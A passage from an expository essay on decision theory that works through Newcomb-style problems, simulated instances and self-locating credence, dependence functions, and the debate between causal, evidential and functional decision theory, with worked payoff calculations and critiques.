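In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) compares this figure with EDT's. If the two instances are certain to choose alike, the advantage of taking one box under EDT is $999,000, exactly twice as much. The CDT instance counts only what its own choice adds, averaged over the two places where it might be. The two instances' contributions add up to the EDT figure.

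Under the logical framing, a single output determines both the prediction and the real person's choice. The simulation argument uses the indexical framing, in which each instance influences either the prediction or the choice of boxes, but not both, and does not know which one it influences.

### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues describe a less accurate predictor, which tosses a fair coin. On heads it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2, without simulating the agent. On tails it runs a simulation and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. An agent who takes one box therefore finds the money with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and an agent who takes both finds it with probability 1/4.

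This is Sleeping Beauty's situation again, with one instance on heads and two on tails. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3. A halfer gives tails 1/2 and splits that equally between the two tails instances, so her credence is 1/4. With a million dollars at stake, both take one box under CDT. The thirder calculates the advantage of one-boxing as about $332,667, and the halfer as $249,250.

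A smaller prize separates them. Suppose the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing, while the transparent box still holds $1,000. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth ¾ × 2,500 = $1,875 and taking both is worth ¼ × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625, so one box is better by $250. The CDT thirder calculates

⅓ × 2,500 − ⅔ × 1,000 ≈ $167

in favour of one box. The CDT halfer calculates

¼ × 2,500 − ¾ × 1,000 = −$125

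and takes both. The next table gives the prize above which each kind of agent takes one box, assuming that an EDT agent is sure the simulated and real instances choose alike.

| | Credence in tails | Takes one box if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | $3,000 |
| CDT thirder | 2/3 | $2,000 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 | $2,000 |
| EDT thirder | 2/3 | $1,500 |
| Ex ante | 1/2 | $2,000 |

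The pattern is the same as for Beauty's coupon because both problems are additive games. Here, the simulated choice adds the prize or nothing, the real choice adds $1,000 or nothing, and neither amount depends on the other choice. In an additive game, a CDT thirder always chooses the best policy.

The halfer's answer also depends on how the predictor makes its mistakes. Neal mentions a predictor whose simulation is accurate but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. Suppose the predictor always runs a simulation and the assistant does the opposite of what it should one time in four. The agent still finds the money with probability 3/4 if she takes one box and 1/4 if she takes both. But there are now two instances in every world, so halfers and thirders both have a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. A simulated choice of one box raises the probability of the prize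 by 1/2. With a prize of $2,500, one box is better by

½ × ½ × 2,500 − ½ × 1,000 = $125

for both of them. The halfer takes one box from the predictor with the careless assistant and both boxes from the predictor with the coin, although the two predictors are equally accurate and offer the same prizes. The thirder takes one box from both.

### Predicting by majority

If a single simulation is unreliable, a predictor might run several and go by the majority. Neal considers three simulations whose choices can differ because the agent randomises. Let p be the probability that each instance takes one box. Most of the simulations take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the real person expects

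1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p)

This is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it exceeds a million dollars by about eight cents. The gain exists because the real person can occasionally take both boxes while most of the simulations take one.

An instance in this problem has a credence of 1/4 in being real and 3/4 in being simulated. A simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better by

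¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000

This is zero at the best value of p, so the best policy is ratifiable. Neal points out that it is also stable, since an instance that expected a slightly higher or lower p would want to correct it. But always taking both boxes is ratifiable too. If the other two simulations are certain to take both, the third cannot change the majority, so the only remaining consideration is the extra $1,000 the real person gets by taking both. An agent who expects to take both boxes every time will do so and receive only $1,000. The argument with three simulations therefore depends on what the agent expects her other instances to do, unlike the argument with one. An agent who gradually adjusts her policy moves towards the best one if she starts with a probability of one-boxing above about 1 in 6,000.

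### Dependence functions

The behaviour of things other than predictors may also depend on the agent's policy. For example, a twin who thinks similarly to the agent, but isn't an exact copy, may tend to cooperate when the agent does. Cooper and colleagues ask whether such cases can always be modelled with simulations, so that CDT with thirding can handle them.

They call any such part of the world a dependant. Its dependence function, F, gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. With two actions, the agent's policy is described by the probability p that it takes the first, and F(p) is the probability that the dependant does the corresponding thing. An exact copy has F(p) = p, and the predictor that is right three times in four has F(p) = ¼ + ½p. The model doesn't require the agent to influence the dependant, so the dependence may be purely evidential.

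A simulation model of a dependant draws a fixed number N of independent actions from the agent's policy, then applies a rule, which may involve chance, to the results. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a model can reproduce F exactly when F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions that can be written without negative coefficients. Each term then corresponds to one possible collection of simulation results. For example, ¼ + ½p equals ¾p + ¼(1 − p), which describes a single simulation that the dependant follows three times in four.

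When the agent has only two actions, there is an easier test. Unless the polynomial is constant, it must stay strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails because it equals 1 at p = 1/2. Under this function, the dependant is certain to act if the agent tosses a fair coin and certain not to act if the agent never randomises. If the dependant runs N simulations and they all return the same action, it must do nothing, because the agent might be one who never randomises. An agent who tosses a coin also produces N identical results some of the time, so the dependant cannot be certain to act when it faces her.

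If an exact model exists, the derivative theorem for CDT thirders applies to it, and the ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. The choice of model does not affect which policies are ratifiable. Adding a simulation whose result the dependant ignores, for example, would change the agent's credences but not her conclusions.

### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the method with identical twins who face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses twice, and a drug erases her memory of the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea wants to maximise her own utility:

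| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This has a negative coefficient, but it is equal to

(1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³

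which has none. Dorothea can therefore imagine that at each awakening Theodora runs three simulations of her, does what the majority do with probability 5/6, and does the opposite with probability 1/6.

There are three simulations at each of two awakenings, plus Dorothea herself, which makes seven instances. A thirder has a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. A simulated choice affects Theodora only if the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates at her other awakening, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3 to Dorothea. If the instance is Dorothea herself, cooperating costs her 2. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

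6/7 × 3 × (2/3) × 2p(1 − p) × F(p) − 1/7 × 2

Ex ante, the policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and the expression above is one seventh of the derivative of this value with respect to p. The expression is zero at p ≈ 0.88 and p ≈ 0.36, and negative at p = 0, where all the simulations defect and none can change the majority, so always defecting is also ratifiable.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante utility | |
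|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.19 | best policy |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | worst policy |
| 0 | 2.08 | ratifiable, but not best |

As in Three Awakenings, both the best and the worst policies are ratifiable. The worst, cooperating with probability 0.36, is unstable. If she expects to cooperate with a slightly higher probability, she will want to cooperate more, and if she expects a slightly lower one, she will want to cooperate less. An agent who starts below 0.36 and adjusts gradually ends up always defecting.

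### Dependence that no finite number of simulations can reproduce

In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five. If she would cooperate with probability p without the drug, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1 with it. Theodora cooperates at both awakenings with that same probability, so she cooperates at each one with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). This function is not a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations gives it exactly. The ex ante utility is 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea should choose p = 1.

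Cooper and colleagues first approximate such functions. The imagined dependant draws many actions and applies F to the proportion of each action in the sample. For example, if three of four simulations cooperate, it uses F(¾). If F is continuous, a large enough sample brings the approximation as close as one likes to F for every policy at once. As the sample grows, the best policies in the approximate problems also approach the best policies in the original one.

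With N simulations at each of Theodora's awakenings, Dorothea is one of 2N + 1 instances. For large N, the advantage of cooperating is approximately

0.8/(2N + 1)

As N grows, her credence in being the real Dorothea approaches zero, and so does the advantage that any one instance sees in cooperating. But the advantage stays positive for every large enough N, so each instance cooperates. Unfortunately, under this approach many bad policies are also limits of ratifiable ones. A sequence of approximations can wiggle more and more rapidly around the true function while getting closer to it, and every peak or trough may create another ratifiable policy.

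The second approach relies on CDT considering only small departures from the policy an agent expects to follow. A simulation model therefore needs to match F and its slope only at that policy, which is possible exactly when F is differentiable there. The number of imagined simulations may then vary with the agent's policy, but she treats her policy as evidence about that number, not as a cause of it.

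The third approach does without simulations. Cooper and colleagues call it Generalised Generalised Thirding, since "Generalised Thirding" is their name for thirding in problems of this kind. It gives each dependant a weight, ρ, and specifies what the dependant would do, τ(a), if the agent were in its place and chose a. If the agent's policy moves a small fraction ε of the way towards always choosing a, these must satisfy

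new F ≈ old F + ερ(τ(a) − old F)

The agent's credence in being at a dependant's decision point is then proportional to ρ times the expected number of visits to that point. Setting ρ = 1 and τ(a) = a for an exact copy gives ordinary thirding.

In the second version of the twins' problem, one choice of weights is 0.8 for the drugged Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's awakenings. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. In Theodora's place, cooperating raises the probability of two acts of cooperation by 0.2, so its overall advantage is

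5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

and she cooperates. Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever F is differentiable, the policies ratifiable under this rule are exactly those that no small change improves to first order. These always include the ex ante optimal policies.

The weights are not unique. If the predictor is right three times in four and an agent expects to take one box, a weight of 1 gives her a credence of 1/2 in being the predictor, and if she is the predictor, her choice changes the probability of the prize by 1/2. A weight of 2 raises her credence to 2/3 but reduces the change in probability to 1/4. With a prize of $2,500, the advantage of taking one box is $125 with the first weight and about $83 with the second. With either weight, taking one box is better exactly when the prize exceeds $2,000. This is convenient for making decisions, but the credences are hard to interpret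 as beliefs about where the agent is, because nothing about the predictor makes 1/2 more accurate than 2/3.

### Discontinuity, shared randomness and reading the code

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, notes that an AI is far more likely than a human to face others who can read the code behind its decisions. A predictor that can read an agent's source code might calculate the probability of each action directly instead of sampling actions. It seems natural to let the instance inside such a predictor choose a whole policy, and to apply the dependence function to that policy.

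Cooper and colleagues tried this and found that it can rule out the best policy. In their example, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. A predictor puts $3 in box 2 if it predicts she will take box 1, and in box 1 if it predicts she will take box 2. If it predicts she will take neither, it puts the $3 in a box chosen at random, and if it predicts she will randomise, it leaves both empty. It predicts each action with a probability equal to the fourth power of the agent's probability of taking it, and otherwise predicts she will randomise.

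The best policy is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time and to favour one box over the other by nearly four to one. Suppose the agent favours box 1. If she is the real agent, she would rather take box 2, which is more likely to contain the money. If she is inside the predictor and can set the whole policy, she wants the predictor to predict box 2, so that it fills box 1, which she usually takes. She has a reason to choose box 2 in either case, so she abandons the policy. If she instead thinks of the predictor as running four simulations and acting only when they all agree, the best policy is ratifiable. To think of it this way, she has to imagine separate draws from her policy even if the predictor never makes any.

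This works only if the predictor responds smoothly to changes in her policy. In another example, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if the agent would drink it with any probability above zero. She values drinking good wine at 1, not drinking at 0 and drinking poisoned wine at −100. The best policy is never to drink. Suppose she expects to follow it. If she is the instance inside the predictor, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe, because the predictor responded to a policy of never drinking. She therefore prefers to drink.

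Cooper and colleagues show that changing her self-locating beliefs cannot solve this problem under two mild conditions. She must have some credence in being an exact copy of herself if one is certain to exist, and none in being in a situation that her policy makes impossible. They also assume that she regards her choice as making a difference to what such a copy does. The difficulty arises because the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly when her probability of drinking is exactly zero. A predictor that ran only finitely many simulations could not distinguish an agent who never drinks from one who drinks extremely rarely.

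The theorems also require instances to randomise independently. In a variant of the two-box example, the predictor runs one simulation and puts $3 in the box the simulated agent does not take, or in a random box if she takes neither. If the two instances toss separate coins to choose a box, the real agent finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If they share a coin, they always take the same box and the real agent loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But an instance who expects the other to take neither will think each box has an even chance of containing $3, and so is worth $1.50 but costs only $1. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable, whatever her credence that she is the simulation, as long as she thinks she might be real.

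### Whether a prediction contains anyone

The simulation argument gives an agent no reason to take one box if she knows that the predictor didn't simulate her. Aaronson closes this gap by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. In his example, someone facing the boxes remembers a camp counsellor's lecture about hiding candy bars, counts the letters in a few of the words that come to mind, and takes one box because the total is odd. Aaronson argues that since any memory could affect the choice, a predictor who can reliably forecast it must be able to forecast everything else about the person. He calls predicting the choice "you-complete", by analogy with problems in computer science that are as hard as any in their class.

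A commenter replied that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Another pointed out that people have limited powers of calculation and cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. The first commenter added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether each person had heard of it and accepted it. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the people who accept it are the ones a predictor least needs to simulate.

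Neal accepts that many predictions involve no instance of the person, and he thinks the right choice depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it predicts from broad categories, such as people's education or the library books they have borrowed, and is right 80% of the time. EDT still recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because someone facing the boxes could not be a set of library records, and Neal agrees with CDT. If the predictor is right almost 100% of the time, he thinks it must run a detailed simulation of the person and the room, since a choice might depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. The person choosing could then be the simulation, so he thinks CDT is right to recommend one box.

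It is uncertain whether anyone could build such a simulation of a human. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown physical state, so the simulation would have to work from a coarser measurement of the brain. Neal thinks this might produce a conscious being much like the original who would sometimes choose differently. An AI on a digital computer would be much easier to predict, since someone could copy its state exactly and run the copy in the same artificial environment.

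Neal also assumes that a detailed simulation would be conscious. If it would not, he says, a person who knows she is conscious knows that she is real and should treat the simulation like any other source of data. But an accurate simulation would reason the same way, conclude that it was real and take both boxes, so anyone who relied on this argument would usually find the opaque box empty. A causal theorist can accept that as bad luck, just as she does in the original problem.

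Cooper and colleagues go further than Neal, suggesting that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on that thing's behaviour or function. If so, she should think she might be the prediction even if the predictor never ran a simulation. This is more plausible when the prediction is certain to match her choice than when it is only correlated with it.

Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem is a good test of the suggestion. The predictor surveys a sample of the population and then treats everyone alike, putting a million dollars in every opaque box if most people would take one box and nothing if most would take both. A participant knows that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, and she initially considers these equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, then taking one box gives her a credence of

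(½ × 0.8) ÷ (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.8

that the million is there, and taking both gives her a credence of 0.2. EDT recommends one box. Yet within any given population, everyone finds the million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

A participant could represent this with the dependence function F(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p and apply Generalised Generalised Thirding. With a weight of 1, she would have a credence of 1/2 in being the predictor and would calculate the advantage of taking one box as ½ × 0.6 × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $299,500. But the survey was over before she arrived and contained only other people's answers, so if she believes she might be the survey, she is mistaken about where she is. The same mathematics would apply if she thought she might be a gene correlated with her choice. The theorems show that suitable credences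 can bring CDT into line with the ex ante policy in a very wide range of problems, but not that those credences are reasonable. Outside cases with real simulations, it is hard to see why they would be.

### Why a simulated instance would care

Even a person who is quite likely to be simulated needs a reason to want the real person to be rich. If she is simulated, the simulation will probably end soon after the choice, and she will never spend the money. If she would then care only about what happens inside the simulation, she should choose as though she were real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

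Aaronson answers that, by assumption, the simulated person's goal is still to maximise the real person's earnings. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* suggests that this might be because she sympathises with the real person, or because she intended to give the money to charity all along. In a later paper, Neal calls indifference "bizarre", because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure of being the simulation. He doubts that it is even coherent, because people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resembled her, would have no reason to care about her own future self.

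The charity answer works because an impersonal goal is the same for every instance. The argument from future selves is weaker. A person who selfishly cares only about whoever is physically continuous with her has a reason to care about her future self, who will have the same body, but that reason doesn't extend to someone outside the simulation. This kind of selfishness may be unusual, but it is coherent. Cooper and colleagues avoid the question by giving all instances a single utility function that depends only on the final outcome.

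With Newcomb's original prizes, very little sympathy is enough. Suppose that when she is simulated, each dollar the real person receives matters to her w times as much as a dollar of her own would if she were real. With one accurate simulation, she takes one box if

½ × w × 1,000,000 > ½ × 1,000

which holds whenever w is above 0.001. Against the predictor that tosses a coin and offers a hidden prize of $2,500, a CDT thirder takes one box only if w is above 0.8.

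## Choosing the output of the algorithm

The simulation argument depends on sympathy between instances, so it does not help selfish players in the twin dilemma. Even if a selfish player does not know which twin she is, leaving the $1,000 costs her $1,000 and gives the other twin $1 million. Under CDT, she therefore takes the $1,000. Under the logical framing, she is choosing what both twins do, so she leaves it even though she is selfish.

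### Setting one value everywhere

Functional decision theory turns this idea into a procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the agent's way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. The agent then chooses in four steps:

1. She regards her decision as the value that this function returns on her present input.
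2. She supposes, for each available action in turn, that the function returns it.
3. Under each supposition, she lets every implementation of the function produce that action, whether it runs in her own head, in a duplicate's or in a predictor's model of her, and works out what would follow.
4. She compares the expected utilities and takes the action with the highest.

Yudkowsky and Soares worked on the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes it as the view that an agent should choose the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm".

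The formula borrows a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, do(X = x) means setting the variable X to x, updating everything downstream of X, and leaving the rest alone. CDT can use this operation on the agent's act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(act = A)) × U(A and S)

FDT uses it on the output of the function F for the agent's input i:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(F(i) = A)) × U(A and S)

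Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

In the FDT graph for Newcomb's problem, the top node is the function's output. It has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the opaque box, and the box and the act each have an arrow to the money. Changing the top node therefore changes both the act and the contents of the box. A CDT agent's graph has a similar shape, with her predisposition at the top, but she intervenes lower down, at the act, whose only arrow leads to the money. For the twins, the function's node has an arrow to each twin's act, and with more instances it would have more arrows. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, likens the output to a common cause of the act and the prediction.

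Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation these arrows represent. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both displays depend on the same sum. If the calculators are both pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, since one would still be pink if the other were green. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

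The theory must explain when two processes compute the same function, and what it means to suppose that a function returns a value it does not actually return. In the twin dilemma, the description of the case specifies what depends on what.

### The twins again

Yudkowsky and Soares give their twins the same payoffs as Lewis did. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. In the table, p is the agent's credence that her twin cooperates. A CDT agent holds p fixed while she compares her options.

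| | What the agent varies | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | her own act | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| EDT | the news about both acts | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | the output behind both acts | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An FDT agent never considers a case in which she and her twin get different answers from the same function, but she doesn't believe that any signal passes between the rooms.

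Suppose the agent is not certain that the twin is a copy. The twin runs the agent's function with probability r and otherwise decides independently. Under FDT, cooperating is then worth 1,000,000r − 1,000 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates whenever r is above 0.001. This matches Lewis's threshold for EDT, because his two credences, a and b, add up to 1 + r.

Choosing an output also solves the coordination problem that CDT agents had in Three Awakenings, where Beauty could settle on pressing Right every day and earn only $100. If she supposes that her function returns Left, then she presses Left on all three days and earns $200, even if she had expected to press Right.

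When an FDT agent observes something, she changes which node she sets, from the function's output on one input to its output on another. She doesn't revise her probabilities before evaluating her options. If Beauty follows this rule when offered the coupon that pays £1 on tails, she keeps a credence of 1/2 in tails and counts both purchases, which gives the correct price limit of 2/3. If she first moved to a credence of 2/3 and then treated her output as deciding both purchases, she would pay up to 4/5 and lose money, as an EDT thirder does.

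### Correlations that bypass the function

FDT and EDT also agree in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 under both theories, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) accept Lewis's charge that EDT amounts to managing the news, but deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it, because other theories also recommend taking one box.

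In the smoking lesion problem, EDT recommends a different action from CDT and FDT. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Without the lesion, the risk is 1%. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that smoking is a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining is a sure sign of its absence. EDT then values abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, and recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because it is better by $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because its graph has no arrow from the function's output to the lesion.

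Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that the two problems must differ in an important way. A CDT agent would make a binding promise to take one box if she could do so before the predictor makes its prediction, because the promise would make the million more likely. But she would not make a binding promise not to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think the lesion case is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. An agent who notices that she would love a cigarette already has the evidence about her lesion, so smoking adds none. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. To formalize the problem, they had to assume that the agent doesn't know her own tastes. She has two possible functions, one for people who like smoking and one for people who don't, and the lesion determines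 which one controls her body. If she has the lesion with probability p, having the first function return "smoke" gains her only 1,000p dollars, because the other function controls her body if she doesn't have the lesion.

Their blackmail case is clearer. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether this is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and she is going to pay, or there are termites and she is going to refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that the house has no termites. If she follows EDT, she therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays.

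An FDT agent supposes each output in turn. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. If her function returns "pay", her expected loss is

1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)

and if it returns "refuse", the loss is 1,000,000t. Her output determines when letters arrive but has no effect on the termites, so she refuses. CDT also recommends refusing. An EDT agent would keep paying for good news for as long as the predictor chose to send it.

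FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor works. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), imagines a predictor that only checks whether a person had a professor who took two boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes here, however accurate the predictor is, because the prediction doesn't depend on the person's decision function. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT fails to recommend one box in most versions of the problem, even though it is largely motivated by the appeal of one-boxing. This objection has little force for anyone who agrees with Neal that a person should take both boxes when the predictor relies on library records.

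### Being one instance or choosing for all of them

In the simulation argument, an instance of the agent influences either the prediction or the real choice, and has to average over the two possibilities. Under FDT, the algorithm's single output determines both, so the agent needs no credence about which instance she is, and can take one box even if she is certain that she is real. It also doesn't matter whether the predictor's model of her is conscious, or whether she would care about the real person's money if she were the model.

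Another example from Soares and Levinstein separates the framings more sharply. Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided where to wait for a traveller tomorrow. If they meet, she dies. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where those who die get to talk to the gods. Her payoffs in dollars are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
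| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is waiting, at least one city is better than Olympus and neither is worse. A CDT agent who is sure she is the real traveller therefore never climbs, and she always ends up with nothing. An FDT agent considers only the cases in which Death is where she is. These are worth 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus, so she climbs.

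Suppose that Death predicts by running one copy of the traveller, and that a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be the copy. If she expects the other instance to choose Olympus, then choosing Olympus herself is worth 500. Choosing Aleppo is worth ½ × 1,000 + ½ × (−1) = 499.5, so she chooses Olympus by a margin of 50 cents. But if she expects the other instance to choose Aleppo, Damascus seems worth 1,000 whichever instance she is. The other instance reasons the same way, so both choose Damascus and she dies there. The best policy is ratifiable, as the theorem about simulated instances implies, but she follows it only if she already expects to. Under the logical framing, she chooses Olympus whatever she initially expects.

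### From superrationality to FDT

The argument that identical reasoners should cooperate is much older than FDT. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport made it in 1966, and Douglas Hofstadter popularized it in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational. In Fourny's (2017) definition, superrational players who face each other assume that they will both pick the same strategy.

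Agents who all make the same choice sometimes do best by choosing a probability of acting rather than a definite action. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in Hofstadter (1985), an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Any of them may reply, and a sole replier wins a billion dollars, but if two or more reply, nobody wins. If all twenty reply or all twenty stay silent, they win nothing. They do best if each replies with probability 1/20, which gives a (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, chance of exactly one reply. According to a LessWrong article on superrationality, Hofstadter worked from examples like these and never published a full theory.

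Yudkowsky shared the intuition and developed it into timeless decision theory, published in 2010. The computer engineer Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, in which the agent also doesn't update her probabilities on what she observes before choosing. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of updateless decision theory. A longer version of their paper, Levinstein and Soares (2020), reached academic philosophers through the *Journal of Philosophy*.

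Wolfgang Spohn defended one-boxing from within causal decision theory in a paper first published in 2011. As Neal reads him, Spohn holds that a person has in effect decided before the prediction, and that her later deliberation only reveals a view she already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reverse it. This is a fair objection to Spohn, but FDT doesn't require the decision to come before the prediction. The function's output is not an event at any particular time, so a person who changes her mind in front of the boxes is still computing it, and a good enough predictor will have foreseen the change.

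### The fallacy of the twins

In *Playing Fair* (1994), the game theorist Ken Binmore called the argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma "the fallacy of the twins". He accepted that two perfectly rational players in the same position will choose alike, but argued that it does not follow that if one chose differently, the other would too. If defecting is rational, a rational opponent will defect even if the player irrationally cooperates. If we stipulate that the opponent must do whatever the player does, Binmore argued, there is only one real player, who picks between a good outcome for both and a bad one, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

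This is a strong objection to superrationality among strangers. Hofstadter's twenty thinkers have different minds, and if they agree, it is because each has found the right answer. None of them can assume the others would share her mistakes. Neal (2026) takes a similar view and recommends defecting in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. He compares it to his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which a person's choice is evidence about what other people do but doesn't affect it.

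The objection is weaker when the agents are exact duplicates. Duplicates run the same procedure on the same input, so they choose alike whether or not they are rational, and they make the same mistakes. A defender of FDT can also agree with Binmore that a single decision-maker is choosing between two outcomes, because on the output reading, that is the situation. Calling it a different game doesn't change which output is better. MIRI's claim that any two agents who know they follow FDT should cooperate is harder to defend, because following the same theory does not make them duplicates.

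### Whether doing better makes a choice rational

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely from its results. Twins who follow FDT leave with a million dollars each, while twins who follow CDT leave with a thousand. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that decision theorists have long accepted that being irrational can leave someone better off. In his version of the dilemma, twins who both confess serve five years each, and twins who both stay silent serve one. He agrees that silent pairs do better but still thinks each twin should confess, because confessing shortens her own sentence whatever the other does. He thinks a fair comparison of two theories puts their followers in the same situation, including what the twin does or what the box already contains, in which case the CDT agent always does better.

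Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some problems reward bad reasoning, as when a predictor gives a fortune to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand, and not on how she came to do it. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. They also reject the argument that defecting is better whatever the twin does. They compare varying one twin's act while holding the other's fixed to asking what would follow if one of two working calculators gave a different answer for 6288 + 1048.

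Schwarz answers that a causal theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent does not control. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here. Those who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take two leave with $1,001,000.

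FDT's graph shows how the problems differ. In the original problem, an arrow runs from the output the agent is now choosing to the prediction. In Newcomb's Revenge, the arrow runs from her output on a different input, and nothing she can return now would fill the box. But this difference matters only to someone who already thinks that she chooses outputs. Schwarz is right that results alone cannot settle the dispute, because CDT and FDT disagree about which results to attribute to a choice.

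Schwarz also objects that the same supposition may cover other people's choices. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, he would probably not exist, so he has children and is miserable. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the story is inconsistent if every generation reasons this way, since someone in the family must have had children for no reason. Schwarz answered that he had meant the match between father and son to be only likely. The case is then consistent, and it counts against FDT for anyone who thinks that a man who plainly exists should not give up his happiness to make his existence more likely.

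Many critics accept that FDT describes good dispositions to have. In the 2026 post, Bentham's Bulldog says that something like FDT might tell people how to program an AI, but that decision theory is about which choice is rational at the time. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* likewise attributes the dispute to the two camps answering different questions. Schwarz is inclined to think that ideally rational agents could bind themselves in advance to taking one box. When they later took it, they would be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision.

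If the aim is to build agents who do well, Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agents care about. Suppose each twin values the other's money as much as her own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If the other defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. The two options are worth the same to her if she values the other's money only a thousandth as much as her own. This works in the twin dilemma because the twins have conflicting interests and sympathy removes the conflict. In Three Awakenings, Beauty's three selves already want the same person to have the same money, and a CDT agent can still end up pressing Right every day.

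## Working out what an output would bring about

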